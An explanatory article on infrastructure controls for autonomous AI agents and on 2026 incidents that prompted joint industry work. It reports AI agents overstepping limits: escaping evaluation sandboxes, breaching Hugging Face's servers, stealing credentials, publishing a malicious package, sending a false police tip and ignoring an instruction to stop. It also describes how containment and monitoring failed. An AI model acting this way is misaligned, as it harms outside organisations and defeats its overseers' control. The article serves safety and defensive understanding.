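# Joint industry work on infrastructure controls and guardrails for autonomous AI agents

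## What are infrastructure controls for AI agents, and why would rival companies set them together?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. An infrastructure control is a limit on an agent that the computers, networks and accounts around the model enforce, whatever the model produces, such as blocking an internet connection or withholding a password from the agent. Engineers have long put such limits on ordinary software. In 2026, after agents from several companies reached outside computer systems without permission, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, began working together on these controls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, but they began to plan common requirements for agents and make joint promises to governments.

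### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools and runs it repeatedly. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, recorded a definition that Anthropic's Hannah Moran gave at a company conference: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Willison's own definition adds a goal and a limit on the loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that some customers reserve the word for systems that work alone over long periods, while others apply it to software that follows a more fixed set of steps.

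The loop begins when a person gives the agent a task. A program around the model, known as a harness, sends the task to the model. The model returns text requesting an action, such as running a command. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops the harness. The growing record of earlier steps serves as short-term memory.

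In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model runs in a data centre while its commands run on the developer's laptop. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that without further limits those commands can do everything the user can do. The model never touches a file directly, so everything it does passes through the harness and the operating system, and a limit set there does not depend on the model. Where a command runs also determines how much harm a mistake does. Deleting a folder does far less harm in a disposable copy of a project than on a company's live server.

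A model-level safeguard, by contrast, depends on the model's own behaviour. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and giving it a written instruction to leave customer data alone. Companies often use the word "guardrail" for both model-level safeguards and infrastructure controls. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes the experience of two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, who had run an agent on production systems for a year. They assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because a planted line in a log file misleads it or because it makes a mistake on its own. An instruction cannot guarantee that the agent will follow it. Because the engineers expect failures, they also want controls to sit where the agent cannot alter them.

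OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how the company relies on a sandbox to limit the model's access, and on training to make the model use its remaining access as the user intended.

### Six kinds of control

Isolation separates an agent's commands from the rest of the machine or network. It usually relies on a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Some sandboxes are complete simulated computers. Others run the command on the user's own machine, where the operating system restricts the rights of the command and every program it starts. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes the purpose as letting a misbehaving model run without compromising the host machine or neighboring sandboxes. Fuller separation takes more work because the developer's tools have to be rebuilt inside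 the new environment, and some tools run only on the original machine. Developers can also train a model to avoid system files, but the sandbox blocks the command even when that training fails.

Network limits control which outside addresses an agent's commands can contact. The strictest setting permits none. A common, less strict option is an allowlist, which permits only the addresses it names. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, an entry that forbids an address always overrides one that permits it. In an account of how its own staff run Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some known ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The model-level equivalent would be an instruction not to upload anything, which works only as long as the model follows it.

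A permission explicitly allows an agent to take a stated kind of action on a stated resource. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three levels for files: read, write and deny. A rule for a folder overrides a rule for the folder that contains it, and if two rules name the same path, deny takes precedence.

An agent's credentials, not its permissions on its own machine, determine what it may do on other systems. Credentials are the keys, passwords or tokens that prove to another system what the agent may do there. The simplest method places a long-lived key inside the sandbox. Cloudflare calls this the least secure choice, because the operator has to trust that the agent will never leak the key. A second method gives the agent a token that proves only its identity, which the agent exchanges for an access key that expires quickly. Cloudflare's own product keeps the key outside the sandbox and uses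 a relay program to add it to each outgoing request. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in ranking these methods, but its reasoning is sound, because an agent cannot leak a key it has never held, whereas training a model to handle keys carefully only makes a leak less likely. The cloud version of Codex similarly keeps secrets from the agent by supplying them while it prepares the machine and removing them before the agent starts.

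Human approval means the harness holds back an action until a person agrees to it. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines what a command can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A model might also learn in training to check with its user before it deletes something, but an approval control blocks the deletion until a person approves it, even if the model doesn't check.

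Requiring manual approval of an agent's actions interrupts the user. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. They offer the figure as an illustration and warn that the ratio changes with the task and the settings. The Microsoft engineers in Jaloza's piece object that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system. They keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Codex users can also let a second AI agent answer the approval requests. The harness still enforces the pause, but the decision depends on a model's behaviour, so the arrangement is part infrastructure control and part model-level safeguard.

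Logging records what an agent did, and monitoring means that people or programs check the record for trouble. OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why, so its agent logs also include the user's request, approval decisions, the results of each tool and any blocked connections. Codex users have to turn on the export of these logs themselves. Logging alone doesn't stop an agent from doing anything, and a log is of little use if the agent can edit it. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an opinion piece by a business adviser, compares this to Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. Its trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million while also running the office that recorded his trades. The adviser argues that no agent should control the only authoritative record of its actions.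 A model's summary of its own work can't serve as that record, because it comes from the system being examined.

The last control is the ability to stop an agent. The loop advances only when the harness passes a result back to the model, so shutting down the harness ends the loop. But programs the agent has already started may keep running, and its credentials may stay valid. A complete stop also has to end those programs and cancel those credentials, which is easier when the credentials belong to a single job and expire soon. Stopping an agent does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted file. Training a model to halt on request is useful, but an operator who can shut down the process does not need the model to comply.

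### A bug fix under Codex's default permissions

Suppose a developer asks Codex to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax on some orders. The shop's code is in a folder tracked by Git, a program that records versions of a project so that people can return to earlier ones. For version-controlled folders like this, OpenAI recommends letting Codex write inside the folder and requiring it to ask before going further. For folders without version control, it recommends read-only access. The built-in permission profile for the first case is called ":workspace" and combines three settings.

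The first setting lets commands change files in the workspace, meaning the project folder, and in the system's temporary folders. Codex can edit the tax calculation, run the shop's tests, see one fail and edit again, all without asking for approval. The profile keeps a few folders inside the workspace read-only so that the agent can't directly change its own limits. These include the folder with Codex's settings and the one where Git keeps its records and its hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically. If the error is in a library of tax rates in a neighbouring folder, Codex can read the library and identify the error, but it needs approval to correct it.

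Reading is much less restricted: commands may read almost anything that the user's own account can open, and the profile adds almost no restrictions of its own. OpenAI allows this because the programs that build and run code depend on files scattered across the machine, and confining reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. This weakens protection, since commands may also be able to read a settings file that contains a secret key for another service. A user can add a rule that denies access to such files. A user who denies everything outside the project has to reopen the folders that hold common tools, or the shop's tests may not run.

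The third setting turns off network access for the commands that Codex runs, but not for Codex's own connection to its model. It blocks direct uploads, including uploads of anything the commands can read, which makes the broad reading rule easier to accept. It also blocks legitimate downloads, so if the repair needs a newer version of a tax library, Codex has to ask for access or the developer has to allow the library's address in advance.

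OpenAI publishes two other built-in profiles. Under the read-only profile, Codex could explain the tax error but would need approval to fix it. The other, which has "danger" in its name, removes the local sandbox restrictions. All three profiles govern only commands on the user's machine. Browser use, connections to other applications, and servers that supply extra tools have separate controls, so a developer who connects Codex to the shop's payment service cannot rely on the workspace profile to limit what Codex does there.

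The same request would face different limits in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, its sandbox has similar rules. Commands can write in the working folder, read most of the machine and connect only to addresses on a list that starts empty. But the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and tool servers on the user's machine run outside it. Claude Code's separate permission rules apply whether or not the sandbox is on. A company whose staff use both products therefore cannot assume that the same limits apply in both.

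### Why rivals would act together

Unlike the developer in the tax example, the owner of a website that an agent breaks into did not choose to run the agent and cannot change its settings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was in this position when OpenAI's agents breached its systems in July 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that other cases then came to light, including the hacking of an Australian government website. *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* (Gibson, 2026) links attacks on government sites in Australia and the United States to the companies' plans for guardrails. A company that picks its own settings bears the full loss of usefulness from stricter limits but only part of the harm from a break-in, so it has a reason to choose weaker limits than outsiders would want.

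On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Harm to outsiders is a good argument for a common minimum of that kind, but a weaker one for letting rival companies write it. Governments could write it instead, and the adviser in Observer proposes that large corporate customers agree on minimum requirements and put them into their contracts.

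Compatibility gives the developers a more direct reason to talk to each other. One company's model may call a second company's tool, which logs in to a third company's service. Codex, for instance, always requires approval for a tool action that the tool's maker has labelled destructive. That control works only if toolmakers apply the label and mean the same thing by it. Identity tokens have the same difficulty, because many services do not fully support them. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototype sandboxes that follow the same protocols and can each run commands for Claude Code, Codex or Pi. So one sandbox can serve agents from different makers, and an outsider can build it without waiting for those makers to agree on one.

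Competition is another reason to set controls together. Trębacz and colleagues found that tight restrictions frustrate users, some of whom switch to the mode with no restrictions. A customer could as easily switch to a rival product with looser defaults, and a company that expects this will hesitate to tighten its own. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes AI builders who trust neither themselves nor each other to control the technology in an unregulated race. The worry is plausible, although neither source measures how many customers a company would lose by adopting a stricter sandbox, and the executives who warn about the race are also taking part in it. Voluntary cooperation may not be enough, because an agreement among some companies leaves the others free to attract customers with looser controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded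 on 30 November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

### Forms of collaboration

Shared software is the most concrete form of joint work. One company publishes a working control, or a reference design that shows how to build one, and others run it or adapt it. GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and building code, runs its agents inside sandbox software that Anthropic released as open source. GitLab and its customers choose which addresses an agent may contact, so the two companies did not have to agree on them.

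Common standards settle such questions, or at least state what any acceptable control must achieve, and each company then builds its own controls. A standards body writes the requirements and may certify or test companies against them. OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one. The body would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had already been cooperating on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). At that point the body was still only planned and had set no requirements.

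In a joint promise, several companies publicly commit to the same conduct. If no law requires it, the promise is a voluntary commitment. One example is the accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Companies can make such a promise much faster than they can set a technical standard, but each signatory usually decides for itself what counts as keeping it. OpenAI cited the accord in November, when ITPro reported that the company had agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems. The evaluators had not yet reported their findings.

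In mutual testing, one developer would examine a rival's models or controls and report the faults it finds. OpenAI's four evaluators do not do this, because they are independent organisations, not competing frontier developers. A rival's engineers know the likely weaknesses from building similar systems, but they also have a commercial interest in the result, and the company under test has to show them things it would normally keep secret.

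## What happened in 2026 that pushed the companies to act?

Between April and September 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing repeatedly reached computer systems outside the companies. The most serious cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer has a model attack practice targets to learn what it can do before releasing it. The companies ran these tests with fewer safeguards than their products have, because a model that refuses to attack reveals little about its abilities. Containment therefore depended on the environment in which the model ran.

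### The breach of Hugging Face

On 11 July, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were looking for answers to test problems. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

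The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Other agents got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

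Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. It published a disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover the activity in its own network, and the next day it linked that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on 21 July.

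OpenAI had earlier chances to find out. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, on-call staff investigated an alert about the same activity and decided the evaluation could continue. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the affected service and restarted its tests, but agents were reaching the internet again by 8 July.

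OpenAI's sandbox gave agents access to a shared internal service that had its own internet connection, so the isolation was only as strong as that service. OpenAI already used programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations, which had no monitoring at all. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the programs with hindsight about this incident. An alert alone would not have been enough either, as the one in June shows.

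### Anthropic's disclosures, from July to October

Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all of them the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It tried to notify the three affected organisations on 27 July. By 30 July, when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

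In the incident that Anthropic considers most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and opened a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model then used stolen credentials to go further into that company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application.

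All three lacked a network limit. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment was used, knew about the error. Checking the connection before each test or monitoring the runs live could have revealed it sooner.

Each model responded differently to signs that its targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and the research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases, but they illustrate why a developer would not want containment to depend on the model's judgement. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure of the model to act as its developers intend). By 31 August, in *Improving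 our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed them to both.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* notes that the researchers had deliberately switched on internet access, and that the institute found no sandbox escape or real-world harm. Because the test was not designed to run on a sealed network, it needed a control that would stop the run when the model went beyond its assignment.

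Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October covered less dramatic behaviour across a wider range of work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of the cases involved federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation, an unreleased model submitted a real government form, and Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the fee. One case arose in a researcher's everyday use of the model, outside any evaluation.

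Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In a separate run, the same model submitted a form several times despite being told to stop before the final step. Requiring human approval for every submission would have covered both cases.

The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police learned of it in the week of the October disclosure and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The police system had flagged the message as spam. Anthropic says the October cases had minimal real-world impact. That is plausible for the examples it has described, but outsiders can do little to check because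 most of the organisations involved remain anonymous.

### Meta, Google and the Australian government sites

In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reports. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* includes Google among the companies with reported AI misbehaviour. Neither article states what the models reached, when the companies found out or which control failed. The two cases add to the number of companies affected but do little to explain why the incidents happened.

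OpenAI has also acknowledged that models in internal training and testing gained unintended access to Australian government websites, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, a short Russian-language report. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that OpenAI had responded inadequately. The report does not date the access or identify the control that failed. If the admission is reported accurately, part of the problem was how people responded to the access, and a sandbox would not have fixed that.

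### Does a common contractor call for common rules?

Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and raised its count of serious incidents from three to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner. That partner is Irregular, since the first three arose in its environment.

A contractor with several clients might have to follow different rules for each, and could misunderstand any of them. One clear requirement, checked before each test, ought to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Anthropic and Irregular had over internet access. The argument for a shared requirement would be stronger if Irregular also ran the tests at Meta and Google, because weaknesses at one firm would then have exposed three developers, but Axios and Engadget do not name a contractor for either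 company.

But a common contractor, Irregular, explains only some of the incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI ran, the British institute conducted its own test, and the October cases came from Anthropic's internal work. The figure of four out of four is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of Anthropic's tests Irregular built. If it built most of them, one would expect most of the failures to occur in its environments even if they were no worse than anyone else's. Repairing those environments would also protect every client at once, without any shared rules.

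The cases better support a common minimum standard for anyone who runs a highly capable model with reduced safeguards, whether that is a contractor, a government institute or the developer. Anthropic took a step towards this on 31 August by asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it said it was also following. By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also checks that the task can be solved, since an agent stuck on an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. The tester tells the model what it may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of making a claim about its surroundings that could turn out to be false. A monitor ends the run if the model goes beyond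 its assignment.

These rules could serve as a draft for an industry minimum, but they are Anthropic's conditions for access to its own models. A contractor may work for another developer under looser rules in the same week.

After the first two companies made disclosures within nine days, the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases did not establish an industry pattern. That was a fair reading at the time, but the later cases make a pattern of weak containment, with several causes, much harder to doubt.

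### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed on their own

Immediately after the July breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work case by case before restoring it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay in place even when unused. OpenAI also required its reasoning monitors for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

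OpenAI replaced the live internet in frontier training with a stored copy of web pages that models can search and browse. On 20 September, a model got out of this offline environment through a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training, used teams of its own agents to look for weaknesses, and resumed on 1 October. It announced the offline policy on 23 October.

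In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that in their search, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. But OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes its admission that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". Both statements can be true, because using a route might alert the monitors. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. Still, the September escape came after it had already removed live internet access, so the company has to keep enforcing and testing that restriction.

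OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, restates the policy. Given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, the company considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. The post describes sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers) and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also concludes from Hugging Face that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone. The company now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools.

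Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its tests, admitting in August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. While its cybersecurity tests were paused, it built a program that detects escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes. A search of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but it did find configuration errors that models had used. Anthropic said it was still correcting them.

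By the time Anthropic disclosed the October cases, it had responded to them by extending its cutoff of live internet access to all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* also says the restriction covers those evaluations, and that it will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Ghaffary mentions only "some types of internet access". Press reports agree that Anthropic tightened access, but not on whether anything is exempt. The company also tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had reported, and says they stopped all of them. This test is necessary but weak, because it is harder to stop behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

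### What the separate changes left unsolved

OpenAI's policy covers frontier training, while Anthropic's covers internal evaluations. OpenAI says that "most evaluation" doesn't need the live internet either, so some evaluations may still use it. Anthropic also allows outside tests with internet access if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its assignment. Agents that customers use to browse and operate websites need the live internet to work. Offline training protects outsiders during training, but it delays a model's first contact with real websites until a stage when OpenAI says it depends more on the model's alignment and on other system controls.

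Neither company has given the public clear criteria for lifting its restrictions. OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company did not describe those improvements. Anthropic's condition, as The Tribune reports it, is similarly vague. Each company decides when its own safeguards are good enough, and one that restores access early could gain a more realistic training environment than its rival.

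Cost makes it harder for a company to act alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in practice require moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Adler was describing a more complete separation than the one OpenAI later adopted, so OpenAI's policy doesn't refute him. But OpenAI did accept great cost and delay without waiting for its rivals, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Competition evidently did not prevent either company from acting after a public embarrassment. It is unclear whether they would keep the limits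 if a rival dropped them, and neither has promised the other that it will.

The companies' separate changes also did little to help the owners of the systems that agents reach. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the first code they ran at Hugging Face. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip and about three months to find its earliest break-in. Once the companies knew, they generally took only days to notify the parties they could reach, though Philadelphia was notified within two weeks. Most of the delay was in detection. A duty to notify, such as the one the Trump administration announced on 9 October, can only take effect once a developer knows what its agent has done. Better monitoring inside each company should shorten the delay, but an organisation in Hugging Face's position would still have no common way to trace an unknown agent to its developer, or to ask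 all developers at once to check whether the agent is theirs.

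## What shared technical controls have the companies built?

Before the July breach, the companies already shared one widely used set of controls, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is a common way to connect agents to outside tools. Anthropic developed MCP and gave it to a foundation that its rivals help to run. In September 2026, Nvidia added another set, releasing software and a hardware design that confine the agent itself. Two industry groups, the Open Secure AI Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI, work on tools and advice. All of these apply where someone chooses to run an agent or let one connect.

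### How an assistant gets access to a calendar

MCP connects a client in the application that runs the agent to a server offered by the owner of a tool, such as a calendar or a file store. Because both follow the same format, the maker of an assistant doesn't have to write a new connector for every service.

The access rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a revision released on 28 July, build on OAuth, the system behind the web page where a person lets one application into their account at another company. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether Thursday afternoon is free, and the assistant has never connected to the user's calendar. The assistant asks for access, an authorisation server obtains the user's consent and issues a token, and the calendar server checks the token before releasing anything. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*,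 follows a similar request for a company document, and the steps for a calendar would be the same.

The assistant first sends its request without a credential, and the calendar server refuses it. The refusal points to a document that lists the authorisation servers the calendar server accepts. The refusal should also specify the scope, or kind of access, that the request requires. Each server defines its own scopes, so the scope here might be "calendar:read".

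The assistant now has to identify itself to an authorisation server that has no record of it. The July revision recommends that the assistant's identifier be a web address where the server can read a description of the application. Dissanayaka stresses that this identifies the application but does not authenticate the particular agent, so the server still has to apply its own policy on whom to deal with.

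Next, the assistant opens a browser window in which the user signs in with the authorisation server and approves read access. The assistant never receives the password. It gets a temporary code, which it exchanges for the token by revealing a random secret whose mathematical fingerprint it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it. Since the July revision, the assistant must also check that the code came from the authorisation server it contacted if the reply includes the sender's name. Authorisation servers do not yet have to include the name. If a server omits it and never advertised that it would supply one, the assistant goes ahead without the check.

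The token names the calendar server as the only service that may accept it. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server must reject tokens meant for any other service. If the calendar server needs data from another system, it must obtain its own credential and may not pass along the user's token. These rules stop a malicious server from using a token it receives to access other services. The Model Context Protocol (2026) revision also forbids an application from using credentials issued by one authorisation server with another.

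Suppose the user then asks the assistant to move a meeting. The token allows only reading, so the calendar server refuses the request and returns an error identifying the missing scope. The assistant can request a new token that allows both reading and writing, and the user may have to consent again, depending on the authorisation server. The refusal is an infrastructure control, which the calendar server applies whether the model requested the change because the user wanted it, because the model misunderstood, or because text planted in an invitation misled it.

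These methods are mostly old. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to the access rules in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new idea among them. The basic design is reassuring because engineers have tested it against attackers for years. But people usually applied it to short interactions between a user and an application, and an agent using MCP may keep working long after the user has left.

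### What the calendar token does not restrict

A token for reading the calendar covers everything within its scope, so if the calendar company offers only one scope for reading, the assistant can see a medical appointment from last year as easily as Thursday afternoon. The token also doesn't restrict what happens to the information afterwards. An assistant that also has a valid token for the user's email could email the appointment to a stranger, and both the calendar and email servers would receive only valid requests.

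The user consents once, but the assistant may use the token hundreds of times. Dissanayaka considers this the main gap in the method, because a valid grant doesn't show that the user would still want a particular action. She leaves it to the agent's own software to check whether consent is still current and whether a request for more access matches what the user meant. Such a check could be a fixed rule that requires new approval after an hour, or another model's judgement, which would make it a model-level safeguard.

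Whoever holds the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it, so Dissanayaka expects tokens to be short-lived. Such limits would have made the credentials that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents obtained in 2026 much less useful to them. But the owner has to set the limits when issuing the credentials, and MCP's rules don't apply to an agent that breaks into a database directly.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. A server can offer its tools to anyone, which is reasonable for a public weather service but much less so for a calendar. The authorisation rules also cover only connections over the web. A server running on the user's own machine gets its credentials from the local environment, without the consent page or limited token. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover these local servers either, so a developer who installs one could by default get neither MCP's authorisation controls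 nor the sandbox's protection.

Developers also have to implement the rules correctly. In February, Nalley (2026) acknowledged in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that MCP connects applications and servers that have no earlier relationship, so attackers could trick users into granting access. The proposed remedies he listed include conformance testing, which checks whether software follows the specification.

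Another group of companies wants to give users finer control over these grants. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, are developing a Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. According to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*, a customer would choose read-only or write access for each task, and the company on the other side would set its own limits. More detailed permissions would come in a later extension. Meta and Sierra said when they announced the protocol that they planned to publish a first specification within the month.

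### Who may change the protocol?

Anthropic gave up formal ownership of MCP on 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation. The new foundation began with MCP and projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). It is a fund within the Linux Foundation, according to CDO Magazine, and its early backers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

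Members fund the Agentic AI Foundation, and those who pay the most have the most say in running it. The foundation lists Platinum membership at $350,000, which includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board. All eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a shared representative. Silver dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation range from $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their number of employees. Universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies can join free as associates, but they have no vote or board seat. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October that it had 305 members.

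The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each of the eight Platinum member companies. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's admission rules, a new project needs votes from more than half the committee, or five members, and then the board's approval. By late October the foundation hosted ten projects. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) reports that one of the newest concerns running tasks in isolation, the kind of control that failed in the summer.

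Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a group of named engineers, the core maintainers, meets every two weeks to vote on written proposals. Paying for a board seat does not give a company a vote on the protocol's text. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses the replacement, according to MCP's succession rules. All these positions belong to individuals, not their employers. MCP's founding governance proposal justifies this rule as a way to prevent capture by any single organisation. Changes to the governance rules also need approval from the Linux Foundation company under which MCP is organised.

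The rule reduces corporate control but cannot remove it, because the engineers still work for the companies. David Soria Parra, one of the two lead maintainers, works at Anthropic, as does Paul Carleton, a core maintainer. Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services are also core maintainers. Soria Parra was the only lead until April, when a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement named Den Delimarsky as the second. An Anthropic employee can therefore still block a change that every other company's engineers want. This arrangement also lets MCP change quickly. The maintainers tightened its access rules in July without needing a vote of 300 members, though a company that disliked the result could decline to adopt the new version.

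OpenAI and Anthropic have used this arrangement to write shared specifications. In January 2026 they released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool display forms and charts inside a conversation. It isn't a safety control, but it shows that engineers from the two companies could agree on a specification and that both companies would use it in their products. Later that year, each company adopted its own limits on internet access without a shared specification.

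### How OpenShell enforces a policy

MCP's access rules limit what an agent can do on a service that follows them, while Nvidia's OpenShell limits the agent where it runs. OpenShell and Sentry, the hardware-based monitor, are the two main parts of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia (2026) released on 28 September and describes as "a safety enforcement layer spanning software and hardware." Nvidia had already announced OpenShell in March, when Ashley (2026), in *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, described its main idea as controls that are "structurally enforced rather than behaviorally requested."

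OpenShell places each agent in a sandbox that can reach a network only through a separate program, the supervisor. The organisation that runs the agent (the operator) writes a policy specifying which files, programs, services and credentials the agent may use, and OpenShell blocks everything else. Nvidia stresses that OpenShell applies the policy outside the agent's process, where nothing the model writes can alter it.

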